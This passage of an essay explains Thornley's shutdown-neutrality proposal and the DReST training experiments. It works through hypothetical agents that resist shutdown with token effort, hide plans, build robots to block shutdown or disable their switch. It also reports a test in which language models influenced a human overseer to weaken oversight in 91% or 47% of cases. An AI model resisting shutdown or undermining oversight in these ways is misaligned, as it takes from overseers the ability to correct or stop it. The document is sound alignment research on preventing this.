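A neutral agent can be reckless. Suppose honest work earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of earning another $100, while stealing earns $2 now but makes a shutdown before the $100 almost certain. Stealing earns $1 more whether the run is short or long, so the agent steals, and its expected earnings are $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to dislike stealing. This answer is reasonable if the first mistake does limited damage.

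The agent also still cares about obstacles other than shutdown. A neutral robot waits for traffic to clear before it crosses a road, because being hit by a car would reduce what it achieves in a run of the same length. One critic pointed out that people can be obstacles too. If they might tear down the agent's factory without shutting the agent off, it could prepare to fight them or hide its plans, which might also protect it from shutdown. Thornley responds that people facing such an agent would probably just switch it off. That seems likely for an agent in a laboratory, but less so for one that many customers depend on.

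A more technical problem arises when an agent's survival is evidence of its strength. Suppose the agent believes that if it resists shutdown and is still running afterwards, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Allowing shutdown scores 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting scores 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one. If the two run lengths have equal weight, the agent resists.

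Thornley argues that such an agent would make only a token effort to resist shutdown. Surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent might expect 11 paperclips if that happened, and it ignores how rarely a token effort works. In Thornley's example, the effort raises the agent's chance of a long run from 10% to 10.01%. The argument depends on weak efforts usually failing, but an agent that could disable its switch by changing one line of code might succeed with little effort.

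The agent may also manage the news, as indifferent agents do. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a long run will earn $3 extra or nothing extra. The agent could build a robot beforehand that prevents shutdown only if the toss yields the extra $3. Long runs then become more likely when they earn more, so their average rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, while short runs still earn $2. If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent builds it. If it costs $1, the sum of the two averages falls from $4.50 to about $3.33, and the agent doesn't build it. People can therefore discourage such schemes by making them expensive, but only if they anticipate them.

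Incomplete preferences might not last either. Philosophers have described sequences of trades, called money pumps, in which an agent with incomplete preferences ends up paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might complete its preferences to protect itself from such trades. Thornley answers that it can protect itself by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but designers only need it to be possible. As with the ever-better wine, though, the agent has to be able to keep a commitment when it is later tempted to break it.

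### The first training experiments

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to choose run lengths at random. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

The agent played the same grid 64 times in a row and couldn't remember its earlier rounds. Its reward for a coin worth c in round i was

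λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ was 0.9, n was the number of earlier rounds in which it had chosen the same run length, k was the number of lengths available and m was the most it could have collected in a run of that length. This is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The factor λ discounts repetition, whereas γ discounts time. If the agent has chosen the long run twice, a third long run multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Since it can't remember what it did, the best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible.

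The researchers measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the run length it had chosen, and neutrality as the entropy of its choice between lengths. The entropy is 1 if the agent splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, using γ = 0.95 for both.

After 131,072 rounds, the ordinary agents scored 0.936 for usefulness and 0.199 for neutrality, and nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents scored 0.900 for usefulness and 0.995 for neutrality. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so neutrality required little extra training. But this definition of usefulness doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run. An agent that always presses the button collects 3 coins per round, while one that presses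 it half the time averages 2.5.

The formula also requires m, the most that an agent could achieve, which nobody can calculate in the real world. The researchers left m out and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m might be enough.

### Tests on larger systems

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, asked whether the training carries over to situations an agent hasn't seen. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms called PPO and A2C. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The test results were:

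| system | training reward | usefulness | neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| language model | ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The networks trained with DReST surprised the researchers by collecting a larger share of the available coins on new grids than the ordinary networks did. The ordinary networks did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST networks from memorising those grids. The agents' choices were less even than the neutrality scores suggest. With two run lengths, an agent that chooses the same one about 78% of the time still scores roughly 0.77. The language model chose more evenly, picking the long run in 436 test cases and the short run in 564, but it took longer than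 the ordinary model to reach full usefulness.

Another test more closely resembled shutdown. In 100 written scenarios, the language model could either earn more overall by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight, or earn more for its run length by leaving the oversight in place. The ordinary model influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, and the DReST model did so in 47%.

That is a large improvement, but a neutral agent in Thornley's sense would never accept less reward at a given run length to weaken oversight. The 47% rate is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned to choose at random between long and short runs and did the same here. Thornley's argument requires agents to do more than choose at random when their actions only change the probabilities of each run length. Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this yet, but plan to in environments that involve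 chance.
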